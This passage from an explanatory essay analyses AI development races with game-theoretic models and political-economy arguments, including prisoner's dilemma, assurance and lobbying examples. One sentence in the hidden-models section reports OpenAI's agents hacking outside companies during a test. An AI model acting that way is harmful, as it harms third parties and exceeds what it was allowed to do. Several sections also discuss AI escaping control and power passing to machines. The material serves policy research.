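Acting alone therefore achieves less in AI safety than in climate policy. A country that cuts its emissions gets a small benefit whatever other countries do, while a careful AI developer may spend heavily and barely reduce the total risk. If AI risk mostly works this way, early movers like Finland, which introduced a carbon tax in 1990, should be rarer in AI than in climate policy.

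### Why companies might race towards a loss

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early formal model of the AI race. Each team chooses how much speed to give up for safety, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing. The teams also feel some degree of enmity, meaning they mind if a rival wins. When one team cuts safety to improve its chances, its competitors have a reason to do the same. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, calls this a race to the bottom. In the 2016 model, the danger also grew when teams knew more about one another's capabilities, so openness about progress does not necessarily make a race safer.

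*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the mental work that people do. The companies believe that being first is enormously valuable, but they also face a chance that AGI will end in catastrophe. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI.

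A simplified version of the model with invented numbers shows how it works. A company's chance of building AGI first is its share of all spending on speed. If the winner spent 20% of its resources on speed, its AGI has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. A safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others. Every company loses 100 in a disaster, including any that have left the race. This version leaves out losses from delay, which the full model includes. The table gives the outcome when each company makes its best choice given what the others do.

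| Companies in the race | Share spent on speed, and chance of disaster | Each company's expected result | Expected result for one that quits while the others carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | +20 | −20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −25 |
| 4 | 27% | −9 | −27 |
| 5 | 29% | −14 | −29 |

More companies mean less safety because each company's chance of winning rises proportionally more when it spends more on speed. Suppose all companies start with equal spending. If a company with one rival raises its spending on speed by a tenth, its chance of winning goes up by about 5%, since it already accounted for half of the total spending. With three rivals, the same increase raises its chance of winning by about 7%. The extra danger in its own system is the same in both cases.

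With four companies, each would be better off if nobody were building AGI, yet none leaves. A company that quits gives up its chance at the prize and is still exposed to the disaster. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the researchers work, that companies may as well take part and hope to win. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical number of companies above which AGI has a negative expected value for each of them. In the example that number is three, but if the loss from a disaster were 200 instead of 100, each of three racing companies would already have an expected loss of 9.

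The same logic can explain why a company would ask for regulation. If a law held all four companies to 10% on speed, the chance of disaster would fall to 10% and each could expect to gain 12.5 instead of losing 9. If one company cut back to 10% alone, its rivals would ease off only slightly, from 27% to 25%, and its expected loss would grow to about 13. Bueno de Mesquita therefore argues that companies may call for common rules out of self-interest.

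Small commitments are more promising. If one of the four companies credibly promised to spend 25% on speed instead of 27%, its rivals would slow down a little too, and its expected loss would shrink from 9.1 to 8.8. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that in the full model, too, a company can sometimes gain by committing to a slower, safer course. The commitment helps only if rivals believe it and, in the example, only if it is modest.

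The effect of capping resources such as computing power depends on the number of companies. In the full model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number of companies, it also makes a catastrophe less likely when AGI arrives, because companies can do more safety work while racing, so a cap would increase that risk. Above the critical number, the effect on risk reverses and a cap would help. A government would have to know whether its industry was above or below the critical number, but nobody has measured this. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

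The most striking result, that companies race even at a negative expected value, requires them to believe that the race will probably leave them worse off. Few executives describe their projects that way. Many may think that disaster is unlikely, or that their company is more likely to win than its rivals suppose. The model shows that rational companies could behave like this, but not that these companies do.

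### When two countries face a prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, applies similar reasoning to two countries. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that reaches AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm c, which stands for misuse, loss of control or war.

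The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country gains, on average, from improving its odds of being first. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the left side is 0.2 × 80 = 16. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is 10 but not if it is 25.

| What one country receives | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Only it accelerates | 66 | 51 |
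| Neither accelerates | 60 | 60 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 35 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 34 | 19 |

When the shared cost is 25, neither country wants to break a mutual slowdown, and the problem becomes one of trust. RAND calls this a coordination game, and it has the same form as the assurance game. Mutual acceleration is still stable, though, because a country whose rival accelerates gets 16 more by accelerating too. This is true whether the shared cost is 10, 25 or 1,000, since the country bears that cost either way.

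*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more extreme version of this conclusion. In its model, the danger affects every player's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out of the decision about when to deploy AGI, and even a larger catastrophe deters no one. This result assumes that one player's caution makes no difference once another has decided to race. The RAND researchers note that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more danger than one. With the numbers above, restraint would become the better reply to an accelerating rival if the second country's acceleration added more than 16 to the cost. Restraint can be stable in models where a company's own speed adds to the danger it faces. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, two tied companies sometimes both pause.

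Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Suppose both keep to the baseline pace but will accelerate permanently if either cheats. With a shared cost of 10, and ignoring payoffs before AGI arrives, a cheat gains 6 if AGI arrives before the rival can respond and loses 10 otherwise. Cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of AGI arriving in that window is above 10/16, or 62.5%. Inspections that detect cheating sooner shorten the window, so they can sustain an agreement even when the one-off game is a prisoner's dilemma.

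*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that overfishing and climate change become easier to solve as the damage accumulates, because countries can see it and punish one another over decades. An AGI race may have only one decisive round, and outsiders may be unable to see a lead or a lapse in safety. But the essay also argues that racing makes it harder to keep control of what one builds, so the prize for racing alone may be much smaller than the players think. If they came to believe that, the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game.

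### What the free-rider view predicts

If the free-rider view is right, we should expect companies and governments that take the danger seriously to ask for rules that bind their rivals as well as themselves. OpenAI's public appeals, reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026), fit this prediction. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that one such rule, compulsory insurance, might even raise frontier developers' profits by protecting the public trust they share. But appeals are easy to make, and a market leader might also make them to burden smaller competitors, so by themselves they are weak evidence for the free-rider view.

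If AI safety is a free-rider problem, a company or country should rarely hold back to its own disadvantage, and when one does, its rivals should hold back by less. In Gan's model, when one lab adopts the pace that would be best for all three, the other two slow down but do not match it. Some safety work should still happen. The four companies in the invented example spend 73% of their resources on safety without any law. Voluntary testing is therefore compatible with the free-rider view, just as modest carbon taxes are compatible with a free-rider view of climate policy. It would be much harder for this view to account for a leader that gave up its lead for a long time with no assurance about its rivals.

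If AI safety is a free-rider problem, verification should also be the main obstacle to agreement. Opponents of a common rule should mostly argue that others will cheat, and their objections should fade as monitoring improves. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, called hopes for a safety treaty fanciful because a country could too easily break out of the agreement and dash ahead. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of AI safety and AI ethics research, similarly found that researchers who write about racing largely agree that competition undermines safety, and differ mainly over whether anyone can make cooperation credible and enforceable.

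The best test from climate policy also applies to AI. If racing is the problem, companies should not oppose a rule that binds all their competitors if everyone can check compliance.

### Whether a handful of players should find it easier

One objection is that climate policy involves nearly 200 governments, while only a few companies, mostly in two countries, build the most capable AI models. Olson argued that small groups are better at providing public goods. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that communities can manage shared resources well when they are small and have clear boundaries, and when their members can watch one another and punish cheats in proportion to the offence.

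The race models partly support the objection. Dasdan (2026) notes in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that in many models the temptation to defect grows with the number of actors, because each bears a smaller fraction of the harm it causes. Gan's calibration estimates this effect for AI. A lab will accept another month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard, a measure of total catastrophe risk, by at least 5.0% with two labs, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four.

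But two labs are still far from cooperating. In Gan's model, the only loss from delay under a common rule comes from waiting for the benefits, and Gan sets this loss at 0.25% a month. Two racing labs therefore demand about twenty times as much safety for each month of delay as they would if they decided together. The RAND model has only two players, who still face a prisoner's dilemma if the prize is large enough.

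Small numbers are also only one of Ostrom's conditions for cooperation. Another is monitoring, which is harder for AI labs, who cannot see what their rivals are training, than for fishermen who can see one another's boats in a shared bay. Dasdan compares AI with successful arms control on eight dimensions and finds AI less favourable on most of them. Dasdan's index also ranks advanced AI as harder to coordinate than climate change, though it rests on Dasdan's own scores for each case.

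The group of leading AI companies may not stay small. If the leaders slow down, other companies can catch up, and a slowdown agreement would then need more members. The leaders could keep the group small by restricting access to advanced chips or buying competitors. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can sometimes improve welfare, but it would also give fewer companies control of a technology that its builders consider extremely powerful.

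## The case that shared danger makes restraint self-interested

Both explanations so far assume that somebody gains by avoiding caution, whether a free-riding country or an industry that a rule would hurt. Some researchers doubt that anybody would gain this way from the most powerful AI. If a dangerous system would ruin its builder along with everyone else, a company or government might prefer a world in which nobody races to one in which it wins. Restraint would then be in its own interest as long as its rivals also held back, which would make the race an assurance game. Neither free-riding nor a domestic industry would necessarily block a slowdown. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that even a selfish actor has no clear reason to go fast.

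### Two companies and a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh asked when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government to make them. In their model, each company chooses its development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and its capability is its total progress so far. The safety threshold is the highest level of AI capability that safety research and institutions can cope with. It rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the companies do.

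There is no danger as long as the more capable company stays at or below the threshold. Once that company crosses it, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both companies' profits. Until a disaster happens, each company's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both earn more when they advance together.

Suppose α is 0.3, β is 0.2, g is 0.5, and both companies discount future profits at 15% a year. Suppose also that the hazard, the yearly rate at which disaster strikes, is the same at any distance above the threshold. The companies start level, exactly at the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at α − β = 0.1 a year. If both keep pace with safety, they move at half speed and their profits grow at 0.05 a year. Racing brings each of them an extra 0.05 of growth, so joint pacing pays more once the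 hazard exceeds

(1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05,

or about a 5% chance of disaster a year.

The calculation is different for a company whose rival will race no matter what. The company gives up (1 − g)α = 0.15 of growth a year if it slows to the speed of safety, because its rival's progress hurts it either way. Racing is therefore its best response until the hazard exceeds 0.15. Above that level, a company with a lead does better to stay at the threshold for a while, even as its rival catches up.

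The table gives the value of each company's future profits as a multiple of its current yearly profit. A pattern is stable if neither company can gain by being the only one to depart from it.

| Hazard above the threshold | Both race | Both keep pace with safety | Stable patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 14.3 | 10 | Racing only |
| 0.10 | 6.7 | 10 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.20 | 4.0 | 10 | Pacing only |

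In the middle row both companies prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh give an example, with different numbers, of a company with a small lead over a rival that never stops racing. If the leader waits at the threshold until the rival catches up, it earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. This small loss is enough to keep both companies racing.

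"Pacing only" means that permanent racing from every starting point is no longer stable, but companies that start far above the threshold may still race. With a hazard of 0.10, two evenly matched companies already above the threshold will pause only if safety can catch up within about 3.2 years. Beyond that, the growth they lose and the danger they face while waiting outweigh the benefit of pausing. With a hazard of 0.20, they would wait up to 5.2 years. If capabilities are already a decade ahead of safety, we should expect these companies to keep racing.

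Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, one cutoff falls from 0.05 to 0.02 and the other from 0.15 to 0.06, because a company gains less by racing instead of keeping pace with safety. But the model assumes that safety advances at no cost, so it leaves out the free-rider problem of who pays for the research.

### Why hidden models make pacing harder

Companies use their best models internally before releasing them, so rivals notice cheating only after a lag, and they cannot erase the cheat's lead by racing afterwards. Fudenberg and Koh calculate how long the lag can be before cheating becomes profitable. In the case above, if the hazard is 0.06, companies can sustain pacing only if the lag is at most about a year. At 0.10, the limit is about 5.8 years. Above 0.15 there is no limit, because racing would lose a company money even if its rival never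 found out. Below 0.05, even a very short lag is too long, because both companies would rather race.

Transparency therefore matters most when the danger is moderate. This fits the case for putting independent evaluators inside companies. But the calculation assumes that a model is harmless until its release. OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies during a test, so a model that a company keeps hidden can cause damage as well as give it a secret lead.

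The model does not assume that companies care about the public. They hold back because a disaster would end their own profits, and they would hold back sooner if they also cared about other people. It follows that the risk of a disaster that spares the companies does not restrain them. If an AI model helped criminals shut down hospitals while its developer kept selling subscriptions, the danger would fall on the public but not on the developer, so it would not be shared in the sense the argument requires.

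### Whether a country would want to win

Governments have more to fear from losing a race than companies do, and advocates of racing usually cite national security. They believe the first country to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that assumption in *The Manhattan Trap* and argue that it makes racing self-defeating.

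If ASI could disable a rival's nuclear weapons, the rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Secrecy would not solve this, because a rival that could not steal the work and keep up would have more reason to strike. A system able to overwhelm the armed forces of great powers would also threaten the country that built it if it escaped control, and racing leaves less time to learn how to control it. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people who commanded it would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens and their own elected government.

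Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. In their example, a country gets 10 if both sides hold back and 1 if both race.

They also describe a case in which a rational government builds ASI anyway. Suppose the United States is about to build ASI and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build ASI, ending either in loss of control or in Chinese dominance, which Washington considers equally bad. A government that cares only about its survival will choose the 10% risk. Stopping would be better only if it thought the chance of a Chinese ASI was below 10%. An agreement would have to convince Washington of that, so the case for restraint depends on inspections as well as on the danger.

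*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts from the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to assume and revises them in two steps.

| What one country receives | Advocates' view | After counting the dangers of a race | After doubting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only it races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

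The first revision rests on risks that technical safety work alone cannot remove, such as misuse of an obedient AI, preventive war and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Racing also weakens the safety work. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of capability.

The second revision rests on doubts that the winner would dominate. A country might need a long lead to do so, and its rivals could shorten the lead by stealing the model, copying its abilities from its outputs, or sabotaging data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only in the sense that it is no longer strictly dominant. In the last column, a country does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, and better by racing if its rival races, so on these numbers racing is never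 the worse choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see further benefits in cooperation that could break the tie, but the table does not include a positive reason to hold back.

The first revision is also incomplete because it lowers the payoff when both countries race but not when one races alone, even though a lone racer could lose control of its system too.

### The cost of building alone

The payoff from racing alone decides whether a mutual slowdown is stable, and *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* concentrates on it. In this 2026 essay, each of two sides either builds ASI or does not, and if neither builds, both get 0. A lone builder wins a prize W if it keeps control and suffers a loss D if it does not. If q is the chance of losing control, building alone is worth

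(1 − q) × W − q × D,

which is negative when q is above W/(W + D). If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, the cutoff is 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the cutoff is 1%.

This cutoff does not depend on how bad losing the race would be, because there is no loser if no one races. The essay responds to Hunter Ash, a commentator who argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. By the essay's reasoning, he would be right only if victory were as good as doom is bad.

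In the next table, W is 10 and D is 90. As in the essay, defeat is as bad as victory is good. If both sides build, each has an even chance of finishing first.

| What one side receives | 5% chance of losing control | 20% chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Only it builds | 5 | −10 |
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |
| Only its rival builds | −14 | −26 |

The 5% column is a prisoner's dilemma and the 20% column is an assurance game. But even at 20%, a side whose rival builds does better by building too, because it gets −18 instead of −26.

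*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) examines when a side no longer has reason to build just because its rival is building. It considers AI systems that design their own successors, and sorts the possible games by the size of the risk and whether a second builder adds to it. Suppose building gives the builder a benefit of 1 and does 1.5 of harm to everyone, including the builder. If a second builder adds no danger, a side whose rival is building gets −0.5 by joining in and −1.5 by holding back, so it joins. If the second builder adds another 1.5 of harm, joining brings −2 and holding back still brings −1.5. Building alone also brings a loss, so neither side would want to build, whatever the other did.

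If several developers could each cause a catastrophe independently, their risks add up, so caution is in a developer's own interest even when a rival is reckless. The risks don't add up if the first ASI determines the outcome for everyone, so restraint still depends on mutual trust in that case.

### When a pause suits both governments

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a moratorium on ASI would serve each government's own interest. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. Racing improves a state's odds of winning, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the ASI. Pausing removes that risk. C is the harm from uncontrolled ASI, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1.

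Suppose the two states are level, the winner takes everything, and neither doubts much that ASI is possible. The formulas that Roussel and colleagues derive give these results:

- If C is below about 1.6, both race. They call this Preemption, and it includes the prisoner's dilemma.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if the other does and race if the other does. They call this Trust.
- If C is above 8.9, each will pause whatever the other does. They call this Safe Harmony.

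A smaller prize makes a pause easier. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe victory, the two cutoffs fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

An unequal race can produce a fourth outcome, Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both raced or both paused. If only the leader pauses, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the laggard chooses to race and the leader still prefers to pause. A leader that responds sensibly to the danger can therefore end up pausing alone, which looks very like free-riding by the laggard.

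In this model, a pause has few drawbacks because it always makes ASI safe and one of the states still eventually wins. A real moratorium might have no end date, so governments might value it less than the model assumes. The 15% figure is the modelers' interpretation of expert surveys, in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

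### What the actors believe

In all of these models, a company or government responds to the danger it perceives. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived danger is growing, citing the open letters of 2023, polls in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future, and the declaration on AI's risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. But alarm about AI can grow alongside alarm about losing to a rival. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, has "Winning the Race" in its title. The prospects for a moratorium depend on how the two fears compare, which the polls do not measure.

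Disagreement about the danger is harder to overcome than a low estimate that everyone shares. Fudenberg and Koh give both companies the same hazard. If one company in their model instead believed the hazard was 0.02 and the other believed it was 0.10, the sceptic would race. The worried company would prefer joint pacing, but its best reply to a committed racer would be to race as well, because 0.10 is below the second cutoff of 0.15. Dasdan likewise notes that accurate risk estimates are not enough, because every actor must also expect a higher payoff from joint restraint than from joint acceleration.

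The prize may also be larger for the person deciding than for the country. A reader of the 2026 essay objected that a leader might see ASI as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. If the prize is as large as the disaster, the cutoff in the essay's formula rises to a 50% chance of losing control.

Some actors accept that the danger is great but trust themselves more than their rivals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls the resulting incentive a "saviour premium". Suppose a company thinks that its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's an 80% chance, and that deployment costs 10. If it trusted both systems equally, it would deploy first once the prize exceeded about 11. Because it trusts its rival's less, that threshold drops to 5.6 if a catastrophe would cost 50, and to zero if it would cost 100. The worse the catastrophe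 would be, the more reason this company has to hurry. The paper cites statements by Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as examples of this reasoning.

This is the most damaging reply to the third view, because it applies to those who take the danger most seriously. It holds only if the company expects somebody to deploy soon anyway. If the company could be sure that its rival would wait, it would not need to protect the world from that rival.

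Even if everyone agrees on the odds, two rivals may settle on racing when both outcomes are stable. In the essay's example, a side should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than

(1 − q) × W / (q × D).

If the chance of losing control is 12%, just above the cutoff where the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, a side must be 81% sure that its rival will hold back before it is willing to do the same. At 20% it must be 44% sure, and at 50% only 11%. Crossing the cutoff therefore makes little difference at first, because a small doubt about the rival is still enough to start a race.

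Some researchers still begin from the prisoner's dilemma. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China this way and finds that each would end up sabotaging the other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. The result depends on that starting assumption, which the third view disputes.

A frightening accident would help decide between these positions. If restraint depends on the danger rivals perceive, an accident that alarms them all should make them more willing to slow down together. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, raising the perceived hazard from 0.04 to 0.06 makes pacing possible, provided the lag is short. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that such warning shots will fail, because the winner would still take everything. But it models a race already under way, in which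 each side expects the other to accelerate, so its prediction fits the last months of a race better than the years before.

An accident might also alarm the public without changing what a government does. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each state as one rational actor, whereas an American administration faces an election every four years and may prefer a short-term gain to the country's long-term interest. A moratorium could therefore fail in one country even if it served the interests of both.

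## The case that AI safety is a conflict between winners and losers

A rule that would benefit a country can still fail there if the people who would lose from it are better organized than the people it would protect. Political scientists have developed this argument mostly for climate change, and the fullest version starts with the assets people own.

### How policy and danger change what assets are worth

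Colgan, Green and Hale (2021), in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, define assets broadly enough to include a miner's skills as well as the mine. Some people own assets that speed up climate change, such as oil fields and cattle farms. Others own assets that climate change threatens, such as coastal houses and fisheries. Warming lowers the value of the threatened assets, and laws against emissions lower the value of the polluting ones. They call both changes asset revaluation.

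Owners fight to protect their assets, and wealth helps them do it. A valuable industry can pay lobbyists, and politicians hesitate to harm it even if it never lobbies. The result of one fight therefore affects the next. If a carbon tax shrinks the coal industry, fewer people have a reason to oppose a higher tax, but if the industry defeats the tax, it keeps money it can spend on fighting the next one.

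An example with invented numbers shows how this applies to AI. Suppose that AI companies' assets are worth 100, that assets exposed to AI's dangers are worth 80, and that the wealthier side decides whether there is a rule. Each year without a rule, AI assets grow by 20% and exposed assets lose 5%. Each year with a rule, AI assets shrink by 10% and exposed assets gain 5%.

| | AI assets, no rule | Exposed assets, no rule | AI assets, with rule | Exposed assets, with rule |
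|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| After one year | 120 | 76 | 90 | 84 |
| After two years | 144 | 72 | 81 | 88 |

The AI side should win at the start. But if an accident or an election puts the rule in place anyway, its supporters have to defend it for only two years before they become the stronger side. If the rule arrives a year later, they have to defend it for three years, and if it arrives two years later, for five.

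The Stanford political economist Steven Callander makes a similar argument about AI itself in *Regulating AI* (2025). He describes a race between policymakers, who need time to learn which rules would work, and an industry whose political power grows with its sales. By the time policymakers know what to do, the industry may be able to stop them. Its power depends on how many votes it can deliver, how popular it is, how much money it has and whether its supporters live in places that decide elections. As a warning, he points to the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections. He suggests giving authority over AI to an independent agency early, or keeping the richest parts of the industry and the parts that employ the most people in separate companies.

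Climate policy has not always strengthened its supporters. According to *Global Climate Politics after the Return of President Trump* (Colgan and Genovese, 2025), a July 2025 law mostly gutted the Inflation Reduction Act, which had subsidized American clean energy since 2022. Three years of subsidies did not create clean-energy owners strong enough to save the law. Colgan, Green and Hale allow for such cases because they treat the balance of assets as a first approximation that ideology and institutions can override. Norway, for example, is rich in oil but relatively favourable to climate policy.

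They expect the fights to get harder once somebody could lose everything, which they call existential politics. The term refers to the loss of a livelihood or a way of life, not to human extinction. In Bełchatów, a Polish town of about 60,000, a coal mine and its power plants employ 8,000 people, and the rest of the town depends on them. People can bargain over a slightly lower wage, but they have little to trade when the town could lose its only large industry.

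### Which AI assets create risk and which are exposed

The assets that create AI risk include advanced chips, data centres, the trained parameters of powerful models, and shares in the companies that own them. Together they are worth trillions of dollars. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* puts the chip designer Nvidia alone at over $5 trillion, and Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) valued Anthropic at $965 billion in June 2026, before it went public.

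Much of this value is expected profit, so a rule can reduce it before any sales are lost. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could delay the company's products or limit what it earns from its best models. Leicht's *Bubble Politics* argues that continued returns on some AI investments depend on political support. Investors who bought at high prices therefore have more to lose from a new rule than they would have a few years earlier.

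Banks, hospitals, software firms and insurers own assets exposed to AI risk. A model that finds old flaws in widely used software makes a bank's computer systems more expensive to protect, and an insurer may have to pay for the resulting break-ins. But these owners do not always want rules on AI developers, because they can also spend money on their own defences or ask for compensation.

Evidence from banking gives mixed support at best to the hope that exposed owners will lead the campaign. The European Central Bank gave banks until October 31, 2026 to fix weaknesses that AI-assisted hackers could exploit (Pape, *ECB tells banks*, 2026). The banks bear the cost of those fixes, not the companies that build the models. American banking groups have fought a rule that makes banks disclose cyberattacks, while asking Congress to keep a law that lets firms share information about threats confidentially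 (Pape, *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*, 2026). Their exposure has led them to seek help with security, but not to support regulation in general.

Many owners also have interests on both sides. A pension fund may hold Nvidia shares and hospital bonds, and a bank that fears AI-assisted theft may earn fees from selling AI companies' shares. Colgan, Green and Hale place such owners in the middle of a spectrum and expect them to switch sides when the balance of their holdings changes.

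### Concentrated costs and scattered benefits

Suppose a rule costs each of three AI firms $10 billion and is worth $200 to each of 330 million people. The firms lose $30 billion, the public gains $66 billion, and the country is $36 billion better off. The rule may still fail, because each firm has 50 million times as much at stake as each person.

A firm that spends $100 million on lobbying and lowers the rule's chance of passing by two percentage points saves $200 million on average. It profits from lobbying even if the other two firms do nothing. Suppose the public could raise the rule's chance by 50 points with a campaign costing $330 million. Each person would pay $1 for an expected gain of $100. But one person's dollar, given alone, improves the chance by about one in 660 million, which is worth far less than a cent to the giver. A citizen who cares only about money keeps the dollar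 and hopes that others will give.

This is free-riding, and Mancur Olson's argument about large groups explains it just as it explains weak treaties. The free riders here are the rule's beneficiaries inside one country. A treaty would not help them, because their problem is organizing against three firms at home. They need an organization that can raise money, or a politician who thinks the issue could advance their career. In James Q. Wilson's 1980 classification of regulatory politics, which Colgan, Green and Hale adapt, this is "entrepreneurial politics". Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general have taken this role for AI and finance.

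*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI law, drawing on the economists George Stigler and Sam Peltzman, and concludes that large technology companies are ideally placed to obtain favourable legislation. Accounting makes the imbalance worse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study that found the European Union's privacy law had cut technology firms' profits by about 2.1%, while the benefits to privacy were not recorded in any accounts. The benefit of a safety rule that prevents a catastrophe would be even harder to record.

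The $200 is an estimate, and the people who would bear the cost have a reason to dispute it. The rule is worth having only if the average person gains more than about $91. An industry can therefore win the argument without denying the danger if it persuades the public that the danger is only 40% as large as it seemed, which lowers the benefit to $80.

As in the two-country example, the public could buy the firms' consent, here for $100 per person. Paying some of the world's richest companies to be careful would be very hard to defend in an election, but governments have made uglier payments, such as when Britain's Parliament compensated slave owners as it abolished slavery.

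### What the view predicts for AI

If distributive conflict explains weak AI rules, we should see strict rules wherever their supporters are strong, with or without a treaty. The Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* describes research by Chinnu Parinandi, who finds that party alignment and institutional capacity shape which AI policies American states adopt. That fits a domestic explanation, though institutional capacity is not the same as the strength of winners and losers. The standard free-rider model also allows modest rules without a treaty, so costly rules in places where the affected companies employ many people would be a better test. Under either explanation, a rule that mostly burdens foreign companies is easy to pass.

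If an industry opposes a rule because of what it costs, it should also keep opposing the rule after China agrees to the same limits, since that agreement does not reduce the cost by much. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that at a summit in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, Donald Trump opposed global AI regulation while Xi Jinping urged the two countries to cooperate on safety. Xi's appeal apparently did not soften Trump's opposition. But Xi did not offer a binding limit that American inspectors could check, so someone who feared Chinese cheating could also have rejected his appeal. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments had also begun discussing guardrails in private.

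The view also predicts that opponents will use the argument "China will not stop" to bargain for better terms. Aklin and Mildenberger interpreted American complaints about the Kyoto Protocol this way. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, Bregman recalls that climate sceptics first denied the warming, then its human cause, then its severity, and finally blamed China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticizes the related belief that regulation must weaken a country against its competitors, and argues that policymakers who accept it give up the tools they need to steer innovation.

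Motives are hard to prove. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman told Congress regulation was "essential" and fifteen months later was lobbying against a minor safety provision. But a person can sincerely want regulation and dislike a particular bill.

Comparing which rules people oppose would reveal more about their motives than comparing their speeches. A limit on development speed could let China catch up, but a duty to report serious incidents would hardly slow anyone down. Someone mainly worried about China should therefore object much more to the speed limit, while someone who wants to avoid scrutiny or lawsuits may use the China argument against both.

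### If nobody wins from a catastrophe

One might object that an AI disaster that killed everyone, shareholders included, would have no winners.

The conflict, however, is over the cost of lowering the risk. People who fear the same catastrophe can disagree about a rule that makes it less likely, because the rule costs some of them more than others. For example, a shareholder might have $1 billion in AI shares and a teacher none. A rule would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills them both from 5% to 4%, but would also take 10% off the share price. The teacher gets a better chance of survival at no cost. The shareholder gets the same improvement but loses $100 million. If they care only about money and survival, they would accept the rule only if they valued their survival at more than $10 billion.

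The disagreement shrinks as the danger grows. If the rule cut the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 25%, the shareholder would accept it if they valued survival at more than $400 million. With a large enough risk and an effective enough rule, nearly all owners would agree, as in the models of shared danger.

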